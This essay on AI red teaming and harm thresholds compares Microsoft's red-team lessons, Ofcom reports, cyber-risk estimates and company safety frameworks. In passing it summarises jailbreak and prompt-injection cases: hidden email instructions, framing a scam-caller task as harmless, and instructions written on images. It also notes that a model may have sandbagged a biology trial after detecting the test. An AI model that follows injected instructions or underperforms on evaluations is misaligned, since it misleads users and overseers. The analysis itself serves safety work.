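*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. Its threat model divides each finding into five parts: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. In one example, a scammer (the actor) sends a user an email with hidden instructions. The assistant that summarises the user's mail has trouble telling instructions from data (the weakness) and outputs a link that could install malware or steal the user's data (the impact).

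This threat model gives testers a way to describe a failure but does not specify which failures to look for. The actor does not have to be hostile. The pharmacy's testers could record the customer with chest pain as the actor and delayed treatment as the impact, although neither appears in the chain's policy.

The lesson that most favours exploration is that red teaming is not benchmarking. A safety benchmark measures harms that are already defined, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams can discover new categories of harm and help build tests for them. When models became more persuasive, for example, the team asked whether a scammer could use one. They built a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. To do this, they got a model to accept the task by telling it that nobody would be harmed, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech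 recognition and text-to-speech software.

None of the five case studies describes a discovery that completely surprised the testers. The closest is a test of whether a model that accepts both images and text would help with illegal activities. The testers tried a variety of techniques and found that the model usually refused typed requests but often complied when they wrote similar instructions on an image. They had not planned this method in advance, but they were already looking for the harm it exposed. A policy that forbade help with illegal activities in any form would have covered this case, provided it let the testers choose their methods.

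According to Ofcom, the social media company Snap similarly gave outside hackers about a hundred descriptions of images that its AI features should not produce, and paid them for each vulnerability they found. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that people who knew little about AI got past the filters through creativity and persistence. The hackers evidently had plenty of room to be inventive with fixed targets, although we don't know what they would have found without them.

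Microsoft's work on users in distress is better evidence for testing before the rules are ready. Testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing someone who had lost a loved one or intended to harm themselves. The team was still developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines would include examples of acceptable and risky behaviour and a list of potential harms grouped by severity. Waiting for them would have left a serious risk unexamined until they were finished.

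Other lessons favour written policies. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start from potential real-world harms and work backwards to the attacks. They also say that judging harmful content requires a detailed policy covering a wide range of scenarios. Their team defines its harm categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, in line with a company standard. Microsoft's testers therefore start with a policy and then look beyond it.

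### When one failure is enough

A single failure can justify action even if nobody has set a threshold. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, and that an attacker could upload a specially made file to reach the company's internal resources. The component was updated and isolated from the network, which did not require knowing what share of malicious files would have worked.

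Bullwinkel and colleagues note that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. A harmful reply from a language model is harder to interpret. Testers may not know why the model gave it, how often the same prompt will produce it, or which other prompts would have the same effect, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful.

The chest-pain reply has some of these difficulties, but a pharmacist who has seen it twice can want it fixed without knowing the failure rate. The chain would need that rate to judge whether the fix had worked well enough to launch. How much can be inferred about the rate from a single failure is a separate statistical question.

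Paras told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example", because people push back. He said his own colleagues look for similar cases, search for a pattern and compare it with known harms. If the pattern is new, they begin the slow work of defining a label for it. This is a good way to write a rule, but a company can fix a failure long before it has defined the category the failure belongs to.

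### Who decides that a finding is serious

The exploration-first view is weakest here. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a model failure is a case where a human would say that it shouldn't have happened. Almost any human would say so about the chest-pain reply. But suppose another tester reports that the assistant always suggests the chain's own painkiller, although a cheaper one on the same shelf has the same ingredient. The chief pharmacist may call this misleading, while the head of online sales may consider it normal retail practice.

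In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues call a risk consentive if people agree on its definition and danger, as with leaks of private information, and dissentive if they may not, as with unfairness. Open-ended testing can uncover both kinds, but somebody still has to choose a standard for a dissentive risk.

Early exercises often let individual testers choose where to look. Feffer and colleagues examined publications, regulations and public feedback, and responded with a long set of questions to guide future exercises, which suggests organisers had been specifying them loosely. Ofcom reports that 324 Anthropic crowdworkers produced nearly 40,000 prompts over eight months. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for a certain group beginning with a certain letter, and then changed the group and the letter. This raised their earnings but explored very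 little, so letting testers look anywhere is of limited use if their pay rewards repetition.

Unplanned findings are also easy to ignore, because no rule obliges anyone to respond. Experts told Ofcom that companies may skip adding safeguards because they are eager to release a product. A tester in one exercise told Singh and colleagues that it was unclear what the developer had changed as a result.

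Testers who explore without written rules still have a standard. Security specialists define a vulnerability as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A tester who sees the chest-pain reply as a failure is applying the implicit policy that pharmacies send emergencies to hospital. The cybersecurity practitioner who told Singh and colleagues that red teams are for the things "you haven't considered" also said that a risk assessment should come first, partly to make sure there is a policy. A company has to decide how much of the standard it must write before it explores and how much it can add afterwards.

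### Exploring first, then measuring

A company can do both in two stages. Before the first stage, the pharmacy chain writes down how much harm it will tolerate and how it will rank severity, which is the order that ISO 31000 supports. Its current severity levels name particular kinds of reply, such as a dangerous dose, so they don't cover the chest-pain case. The chain redefines them by what could happen to the customer. At level 3 someone could need hospital treatment, at level 2 someone could lose money or privacy, and level 1 covers everything milder.

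The testers then explore the assistant with a description of it and the same access as a customer, but no list of failures to look for. A few limits still apply because, as Ofcom points out, producing some kinds of illegal content is a crime even in a test. The testers record anything odd, including nonsensical replies. The safety company ActiveFence scores such replies separately from refusals, because a model that failed to understand a dangerous request may answer it once it becomes more capable.

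Next, the chain sorts the findings. Testers try to reproduce each one with several wordings to see whether it was a fluke, and two pharmacists assign it a severity level. The chest-pain reply is level 3, so the chain fixes it immediately. The pharmacists disagree about the severity of the own-brand painkiller finding, so the chief pharmacist decides.

The chain then adds a category for emergencies to its policy. If a customer describes a symptom on a list kept by the pharmacists, the assistant must tell the customer to call an ambulance before it says anything else. The chain derives the limit on failures from the harm it agreed to tolerate at the start, as it did for doses.

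In the second stage, the chain freezes the policy and measures the assistant with new conversations, as it did after the trial week. Testers who find a weakness keep probing it, so the share of failures in the exploratory conversations reflects their choices as much as the assistant's behaviour.

People who want the policy written first can object that the chain is now writing rules after seeing how its product fails, which is what they wanted to prevent. Fixing the tolerated harm and the severity scale beforehand reduces the temptation to excuse those failures. The chain can reduce it further by agreeing that exploration may add or tighten rules before the launch, but may not loosen any. Likewise, a new harm found during the measured round does not change the failure rate, but the chief pharmacist can stop the launch because of it. Otherwise the frozen policy would require the chain to ignore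 such a harm even if it were as serious as a heart attack. With this rule, some launches will be late because of findings that turn out to be minor.

Writing the definitions adds little work. Ofcom estimates that a fictional social media service would need 143 person-days to test a chatbot for eating disorder content, of which setting objectives and agreeing the scope would take 12, or about 8 per cent. Ofcom accepts open-ended testing as a legitimate aim, but its list of good practices includes defining the harm clearly, with examples, and setting safety thresholds. The larger workload is likely to come after exploration, when the company has more harms to measure than it has resources for. Paras warned that choosing to measure one harm first delays understanding and fixing the others.

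### Whether a policy narrows the search

Researchers could test the claim that a prior policy reduces the number of new harms found. Paras's remark about lists comes from experience, and the people Singh and colleagues interviewed had good reason to know, but their testimony does not measure the effect. Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's make-up and instructions can significantly change the results, including the range of risks covered, which makes the effect plausible but does not show how large it is. Comparing Anthropic's open-ended exercise with the 21 categories at DEF CON would not settle the matter, because the testers, models and incentives all differed.

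A fair experiment would randomly assign testers to three groups and give them the same system, hours and pay. One group would receive the policy at the start, another would never receive it, and the third would explore freely and receive it halfway through. Judges who did not know which group had produced a finding would merge duplicates, decide which harms fell outside the policy, and rate their severity. The experiment would compare the number of distinct new harms each group found per hour of testing, because counting successful attacks would reward testers for repeating an easy trick.

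If the group with the policy found fewer serious new harms than the group without one, those who favor exploring first would be right that writing rules first makes testers miss such harms. The researchers should also count the known harms that each group missed, since testers without a list may find more new harms but overlook obvious ones. A follow-up after release could show which of the new harms users encountered.

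Neither Microsoft's paper nor Ofcom's contains such a comparison, so anyone relying on them has to judge the size of the effect for themselves. The third group's results would matter most to the pharmacy chain. If that group found as many new harms as the group without a list, and missed as few known harms as the group with the policy, the chain could get both benefits by handing out the policy later.

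## Setting a threshold as a probability of harm

The pharmacy chain has to decide how much harm it will tolerate, whether it explores first or writes its full policy first. Its current limit of one dangerous dosing answer in five months counts answers rather than harm, and a dangerous answer hurts nobody if the customer ignores it. Supporters of risk thresholds would have the chain set a limit on the probability that somebody is harmed.

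Koessler and colleagues make a detailed case for this approach. In symbols, a simple risk threshold looks like this:

P(harm of at least size S) ≤ p

Here S is the size of the harm and p is the highest acceptable probability that it occurs within a stated period. Suppose the chain's pharmacists estimate that one dangerous answer in 20 puts a child in hospital. The chain tolerates 2.4 dangerous answers a year, so it should expect 0.12 admissions a year, which means the yearly probability of at least one is about 11 per cent. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 led to a death, the yearly probability of a death would be about 0.24 per cent. On these estimates, an 11 per cent yearly chance of a child in hospital is the same limit as one dangerous answer every five months, but the chief pharmacist may find it much harder to sign for.

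A threshold may contain several pairs of S and p, and regulators who set limits on deaths usually use more than one pair. S can also be an event that might lead to harm, as in the pharmacy's original limit, or such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but that it is harder to decide what likelihood is acceptable.

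### Added risk and the scope of the limit

Parents gave children wrong doses long before chatbots existed. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the marginal risk:

P(harm of at least S with the system) − P(harm of at least S without it) ≤ d

The increase, d, should be absolute rather than relative, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

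Companies already choose different baselines for what would happen without their system. If they may include systems they expect competitors to release in that baseline, each company can justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will be reckless.

The number also means little until someone has decided which harms it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. If a company split one risk into ten and applied the original limit to each part, it would allow ten times as much total risk.

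A threshold also depends on the period and area it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon can take years, so that limit could leave it out. American nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, whereas harm from an AI system can occur anywhere. The threshold also needs a rule about which causes of harm count. It might include damage done by criminals who use the system but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

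### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

As long as estimates of AI risk remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company chooses an acceptable level of risk, then builds a risk model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check whether the system has reached it.

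Setting thresholds as probabilities of harm lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Without a common measure, it might set its threshold for cyberattacks at a much higher level of risk than its threshold for biological weapons without noticing. A company that considers likelihood can also loosen a threshold that is too strict, for example where criminals have no access to the model or defences have improved.

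Risk thresholds may also inform a release decision directly. Exceeding one could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given its own risk estimate, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it partly restores the company's freedom to argue its case after the fact, which a threshold was supposed to remove.

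A company that cannot move a fixed limit may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among several assessors. For example, one might judge how much a model helps with planning a biological attack, and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. No single assessor could then easily push the overall estimate towards the result the company wants.

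### How other industries justify their limits

American aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. Setting such a limit requires a unit of exposure that everyone can count and failure rates that engineers can estimate from the parts of the aircraft. AI has no agreed equivalent of the flight-hour. A conversation with the pharmacy assistant and a week of autonomous programming are both uses of a model, but they expose people to very different risks.

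British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For someone who lived beside a plant for 50 years, these limits correspond to chances of dying of about 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000.

When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require the operator to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that originated in a British law of 1974. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. To do this, the operator must know which measures are available, what they cost and how much risk each removes. The pharmacy chain could estimate all three for a better filter, but a developer often cannot say how much a new safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe.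 Koessler and colleagues report that critics also consider ALARP vague and say it leads to excessive caution.

The two outer limits still need a justification. Some regulators look at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving. They assume that people understood and chose those risks, and that accepting a risk for oneself is like having a company impose it. These assumptions are doubtful for AI, since a hospital patient whose operation is cancelled because of a cyberattack never agreed to that risk.

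Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. That works only if the activities have similar benefits and expose people in similar ways. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, which is reasonable for people living near a factory. If an AI system exposed all eight billion people on Earth to the same risk, the limit would permit an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

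Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. A developer looking for a precedent could pick a number anywhere in that range. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents, lowering the permitted probability faster than the death toll rises. A Dutch nuclear limit, for example, is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million per year for one with 100 deaths.

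The European transport rule known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one. The rule assumes that the old system did the same job and that its risk was acceptable. The pharmacy chain could apply it by comparing its assistant with the telephone line that its pharmacists used to answer, but a frontier model has no such predecessor. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related principle under which an increase in one risk may be acceptable if another falls by at least as much. The pharmacy could then accept more wrong doses in exchange for fewer leaked orders, but someone would have to decide how many leaks are as bad as one overdose.

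Cost-benefit analysis makes the trade between risk and benefit explicit. Maritime regulators have calculated how much benefit society should receive for each death it risks. They derived the ratio from aviation, where the statistics are good, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because some harms are hard to quantify.

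None of these methods gives a developer a number it can adopt as is. A government could settle by political decision how to weigh benefits against deaths, but not how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Estimating the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cybercrime is one of the better places to try the calculation, because it already causes losses that people record. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much harm a highly capable model would add each year. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

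expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Expected harm is an average, so it is less informative than the probability of a harm of a given size. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could consist of a million frauds of $1,000 each, or a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion at once. Most people would worry about these differently.

Anterola and colleagues use a recent estimate of the worldwide damage from cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, as their baseline without AI. The estimate has a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

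They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords, accounts for $80 billion, based on 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 per success. Attempts to compromise a whole country's systems are at the other extreme, with 12 a year, the same success rate and $10 billion per success.

Next they estimate what AI adds, taking Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as their example. In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 tries. Anterola and colleagues therefore give AI-assisted ransomware attacks on large companies a 60 per cent chance of success. They assume that AI increases the number of attempts by a tenth, from 50,000 to 55,000:

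5,000 extra attempts × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Phishing adds $19.2 billion, assuming 16 million extra attempts with a success rate of 12 per cent. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if the developer offers the model to the public through an API, which lets customers' programs use it.

In the final step, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor that reflects who can use the model and how. The factor is 1 for a public API and 2 for open weights, where anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. For an API restricted to vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for state-level attackers, who are better at posing as legitimate customers. The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year for three values of the baseline.

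| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through a public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

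Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point. They take the figure from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total. To get below it, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under a public API. This turns a limit on harm into a target for safeguards, which red teamers could help to check by measuring how often jailbreaks succeed, and auditors by measuring how often impostors pass the identity checks.

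### How much the cyber estimate can bear

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. The $500 billion and the 6 successes in 10 tries come from outside sources, but they assumed the division into ten types of attack, the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure factors. They chose the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion, so the matching total is not evidence that the individual figures are right.

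Even the 60 per cent is uncertain. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the estimated probabilities for each phase of a similar attack, they get 8.4 per cent. They do not resolve the discrepancy. A simulation measures what a model can do in a controlled environment, not how often criminals would succeed against real companies.

The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts from 10 to 12 per cent as well, that alone would add $16 billion. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If that help halved the harm from phishing and other common attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

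These corrections leave public access far above $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues make strong claims only about that result. But the result is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, because common attacks such as phishing and fraud make up 73 per cent of the total. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year, nearly 50 times the reference point. Both models exceed $1 billion so easily that a developer could not use it as a threshold to decide which of them needs stronger protection. Either $1 billion a year is much stricter than what society already tolerates from AI, or the estimates for common attacks are too high.

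Anterola and colleagues in effect concede this in their proposed minimum standard, which requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all. They say that this trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. Like Koessler and colleagues, they use the estimate of harm to explain why an ability matters, and then test for the ability. The estimate is most useful for comparing release conditions. On their assumptions, restricting access to vetted customers reduces the harm about 200-fold, whereas safety filters reduce it by less than half. A company can find out whether real identity checks work that well.

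### Why the method gave no number for biological risk

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but do not produce an estimate. In cybercrime, all three quantities can be partly tied to recorded events. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how many people attempt one in a typical year, how often they succeed or how many people they would harm. Experts can supply numbers, but there is no record to check them against.

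The calculation requires a probability for each stage of an attack: planning it, obtaining an agent, preparing the agent and releasing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of forming a workable plan, a 10 per cent chance of obtaining the material, a 5 per cent chance of preparing it and a 5 per cent chance of releasing it. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 8,000. A chatbot that made planning certain to succeed would raise this to 1 in 4,000. Nearly every attempt would still fail at the later stages, which depend on physical work and hands-on skill.

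Most existing tests measure the wrong part of this chain. Models already score close to the maximum on written questions about planning, so higher scores there are weak evidence about the chance of a completed attack. Practical skills are harder to test. Anthropic has run trials comparing people's performance on a protocol with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but testers judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model might also have given less help than it could because it detected the test.

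The later stages may not keep people safe. An attacker may have several ways to obtain or release an agent, which makes success at those stages more likely than an estimate for any single route would suggest. AI tools for biological design and automated laboratories may also weaken the physical barriers. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the missing evidence is expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, collected by a method that all companies accept. Until somebody collects them, a stated probability of a biological catastrophe would mostly depend on which experts were chosen.

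For AI that speeds up AI research, they do not attempt to model the harm at all, because nothing comparable has happened before.

### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

The cyber estimate treats the ten types of attack as separate and adds them up, although they are connected. A stolen password, for example, may be the first step in a ransomware attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a tool that can represent such connections. They object to yes-or-no thresholds, which class a model just above the line as dangerous and one just below it as safe. They would instead estimate the probability that a model creates an intolerable risk, and revise it as evidence arrives.

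They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity, or node, has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

A network with two nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. Let one node be whether criminals can get a model to write convincing phishing messages, and the other whether losses from phishing double within a year. Suppose experts put the first at 60 per cent. They think that losses have a 50 per cent chance of doubling if criminals can get such messages, and a 10 per cent chance if they cannot. The probability that losses double is then:

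0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

Suppose a red team finds that the model's safeguards resist most attempts, and the experts lower the 60 per cent to 30. The result falls to 0.22, so the safeguards would have brought the risk below a policy limit of 0.25. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If losses did double, the original numbers would give an 88 per cent probability that criminals had been getting convincing messages from the model.

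This defines how red-team results are used to estimate risk, which an attack success rate alone does not do. A company can also vary each input to see which one changes the estimate most, and use that to decide what to test next.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study and collect evidence for possible nodes, such as how realistic the messages are and how much of their work attackers can automate. In one experiment, messages from a fully automated system persuaded 54 per cent of recipients to click, about as many as messages by human experts and far more than the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Another source counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. Inputs like this count are hard to interpret, because the increase began before capable chatbots were widely available and has other possible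 causes.

The paper describes a method and does not propose a definitive threshold. Its sample threshold still refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in company frameworks. They hope that breaking the phrase down into nodes will make it measurable, but somebody still has to decide which combination of node states counts as dramatic.

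Networks quickly become hard to fill in as they grow. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts will have useful opinions about few of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that standard networks cannot represent feedback loops, such as defenders responding to a new attack and attackers adapting in turn. They compare networks with methods built on separate scenarios, like those Anterola and colleagues use, and find no consensus on which approach suits which risk. For a first estimate, separate scenarios are easier for outsiders to check. A network is worth the extra work once there is enough evidence to show how its parts affect one another.

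### The objection that AI has no failure records

A sceptic could still think it premature to set a probability threshold for frontier AI. Aviation can state a limit of one in a billion because it has a long record of flights, failures and tested components. Frontier AI has few recorded incidents and keeps changing, so last year's failures may be of little use in predicting how next year's model will fail.

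Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries debated this with AI developers at a meeting during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to a summary on the OECD's AI website, some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. History partly supports them. In 1975, American regulators published a study that estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident without a long list of past catastrophes, by breaking such an accident down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities.

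They did need smaller failures that they could identify in advance and observe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says the comparison fails here, because AI systems do many different things in open-ended settings and their possible failures are hard to list. The nuclear example therefore answers the objection that no AI catastrophe has happened yet, but not the objection that AI has no well-understood parts from which to calculate the probability of one. How serious this problem is depends on the harm. The pharmacy chain can measure how often its assistant gives a dangerous dose. Cybercrime has some observable steps, and biological attacks have hardly any.

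Another reply is that people can gather the missing records. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Jackson and colleagues point to ship collisions and chemical accidents, where analysts have built useful networks from expert judgment and little data. But time alone may not improve the records for AI. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part in finding or exploiting them. As criminals use AI more, it also gets harder to know what they would have achieved without it. Researchers may have to measure the difference in experiments, by giving a model to some participants and not to others.

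The strongest reply is that a company accepts some probability of harm whenever it releases a model, whether or not it estimates that probability. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose release raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by 0.01 per cent. If the company writes down its estimate, outsiders can at least dispute it.

A probability threshold can also create false confidence. Participants at the Paris meeting warned that numbers can hide the value judgments behind a threshold, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can conceal uncertainty. An honest estimate for a rare catastrophe might run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a range that includes a limit of 1 in 10,000. The company would then need a rule, agreed beforehand, for which end of the range to compare with the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest larger safety margins for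 more serious and irreversible harms. For a catastrophe, that means using the pessimistic end, which would often require a developer to delay a release because of uncertainty about the risk.

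## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Most frontier developers set limits on what a model can do rather than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Testers can give a model a copy of a company network and see whether it breaks in, but nobody can observe a 1 in 10,000 chance that criminals will shut down a power grid.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for capability thresholds. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like Koessler and colleagues, it considers risk thresholds the most directly tied to harm, but hard to use at present. Training compute is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss a small model with dangerous capabilities and flag a large harmless one. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and easier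 to measure than the probability of harm.

The forum's members wrote the frameworks it defends, so it isn't neutral. But Anterola and colleagues wanted a number for biological risk and could not produce one, which supports the forum's point.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers check whether a model has reached a capability threshold. They use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can then ask for more evidence, such as red teaming by experts, before it judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

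Tests can show more convincingly that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model later released as GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

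A single working attack proves that a model can produce one, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better prompts or tools might have succeeded. OpenAI therefore treats any one measurement as a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Two cyber thresholds compared

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the forum names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk in its framework. The members do not all set the same threshold for that risk.

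OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

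Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In its work on this threshold, the company studied several high-impact attacks, estimated with experts what each step cost, and asked how much AI could reduce that cost.

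Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in the invoicing software that small firms use. It would reach High because it has automated the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. But if an attack on a power grid costs $5 million, and finding flaws accounts for $200,000 of that, a model that did this step for free would reduce the cost to $4.8 million, or by 4 per cent. If few additional groups could afford the attack at that price, the model might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

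Conversely, a model might add a great deal of expected harm without reaching High. It could automate nothing but still give a skilled team much better advice on attacking the grid. Whether it reached High would depend on whether OpenAI counted good advice as removing a bottleneck. So a customer who reads that two models are "below the cyber threshold" can't conclude that they are equally safe.

The difference remains in newer documents. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 and kept the cyber wording from September 2025. It added lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, including weapons of mass destruction, but not for cyberattacks.

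In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) writes that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The upper two of the new document's three cyber tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, but the two documents define severe harm very differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That the cyber thresholds are so similar despite a more than hundredfold difference in dollars suggests that OpenAI did not calculate them from the size of the harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports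 that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent. Meta identifies which scenarios could lead to those outcomes and which abilities they require, such as doctoral-level knowledge of biology. It then rates the risk as moderate, high or critical for the planned form of release, so the same model could receive a higher rating if anyone could download it. This approach accounts for some of the context that a pure capability threshold leaves out, but it requires more judgment about how events would unfold.

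### From a dangerous ability to a tested safeguard

The forum describes two thresholds applied in sequence. When a model reaches the first, a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards. The second then determines whether the developer may release the model or continue training it. The forum argues that this sequence keeps developers from building expensive safeguards too early or too late.

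The red team's task differs between the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold. At the capability threshold, testers try to show that the model without safeguards can do something dangerous. Once it can, they attack the model with safeguards in place and try to make it do the same thing for someone who shouldn't have that help. The developer needs a safeguard threshold to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

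OpenAI asks its staff to list the ways a release could lead to severe harm. For each safeguard against these harms, the staff choose how to measure it and set an "efficacy threshold". The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind tests its safeguards using measures such as refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks. It accepts the safeguards if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". Neither framework attaches a number to these phrases.

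The release of Astra shows why this matters to red teamers. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). But its announcement gives no pass mark for the test, which Astra would have passed if the mark were 90 per cent but failed if it were 95 per cent.

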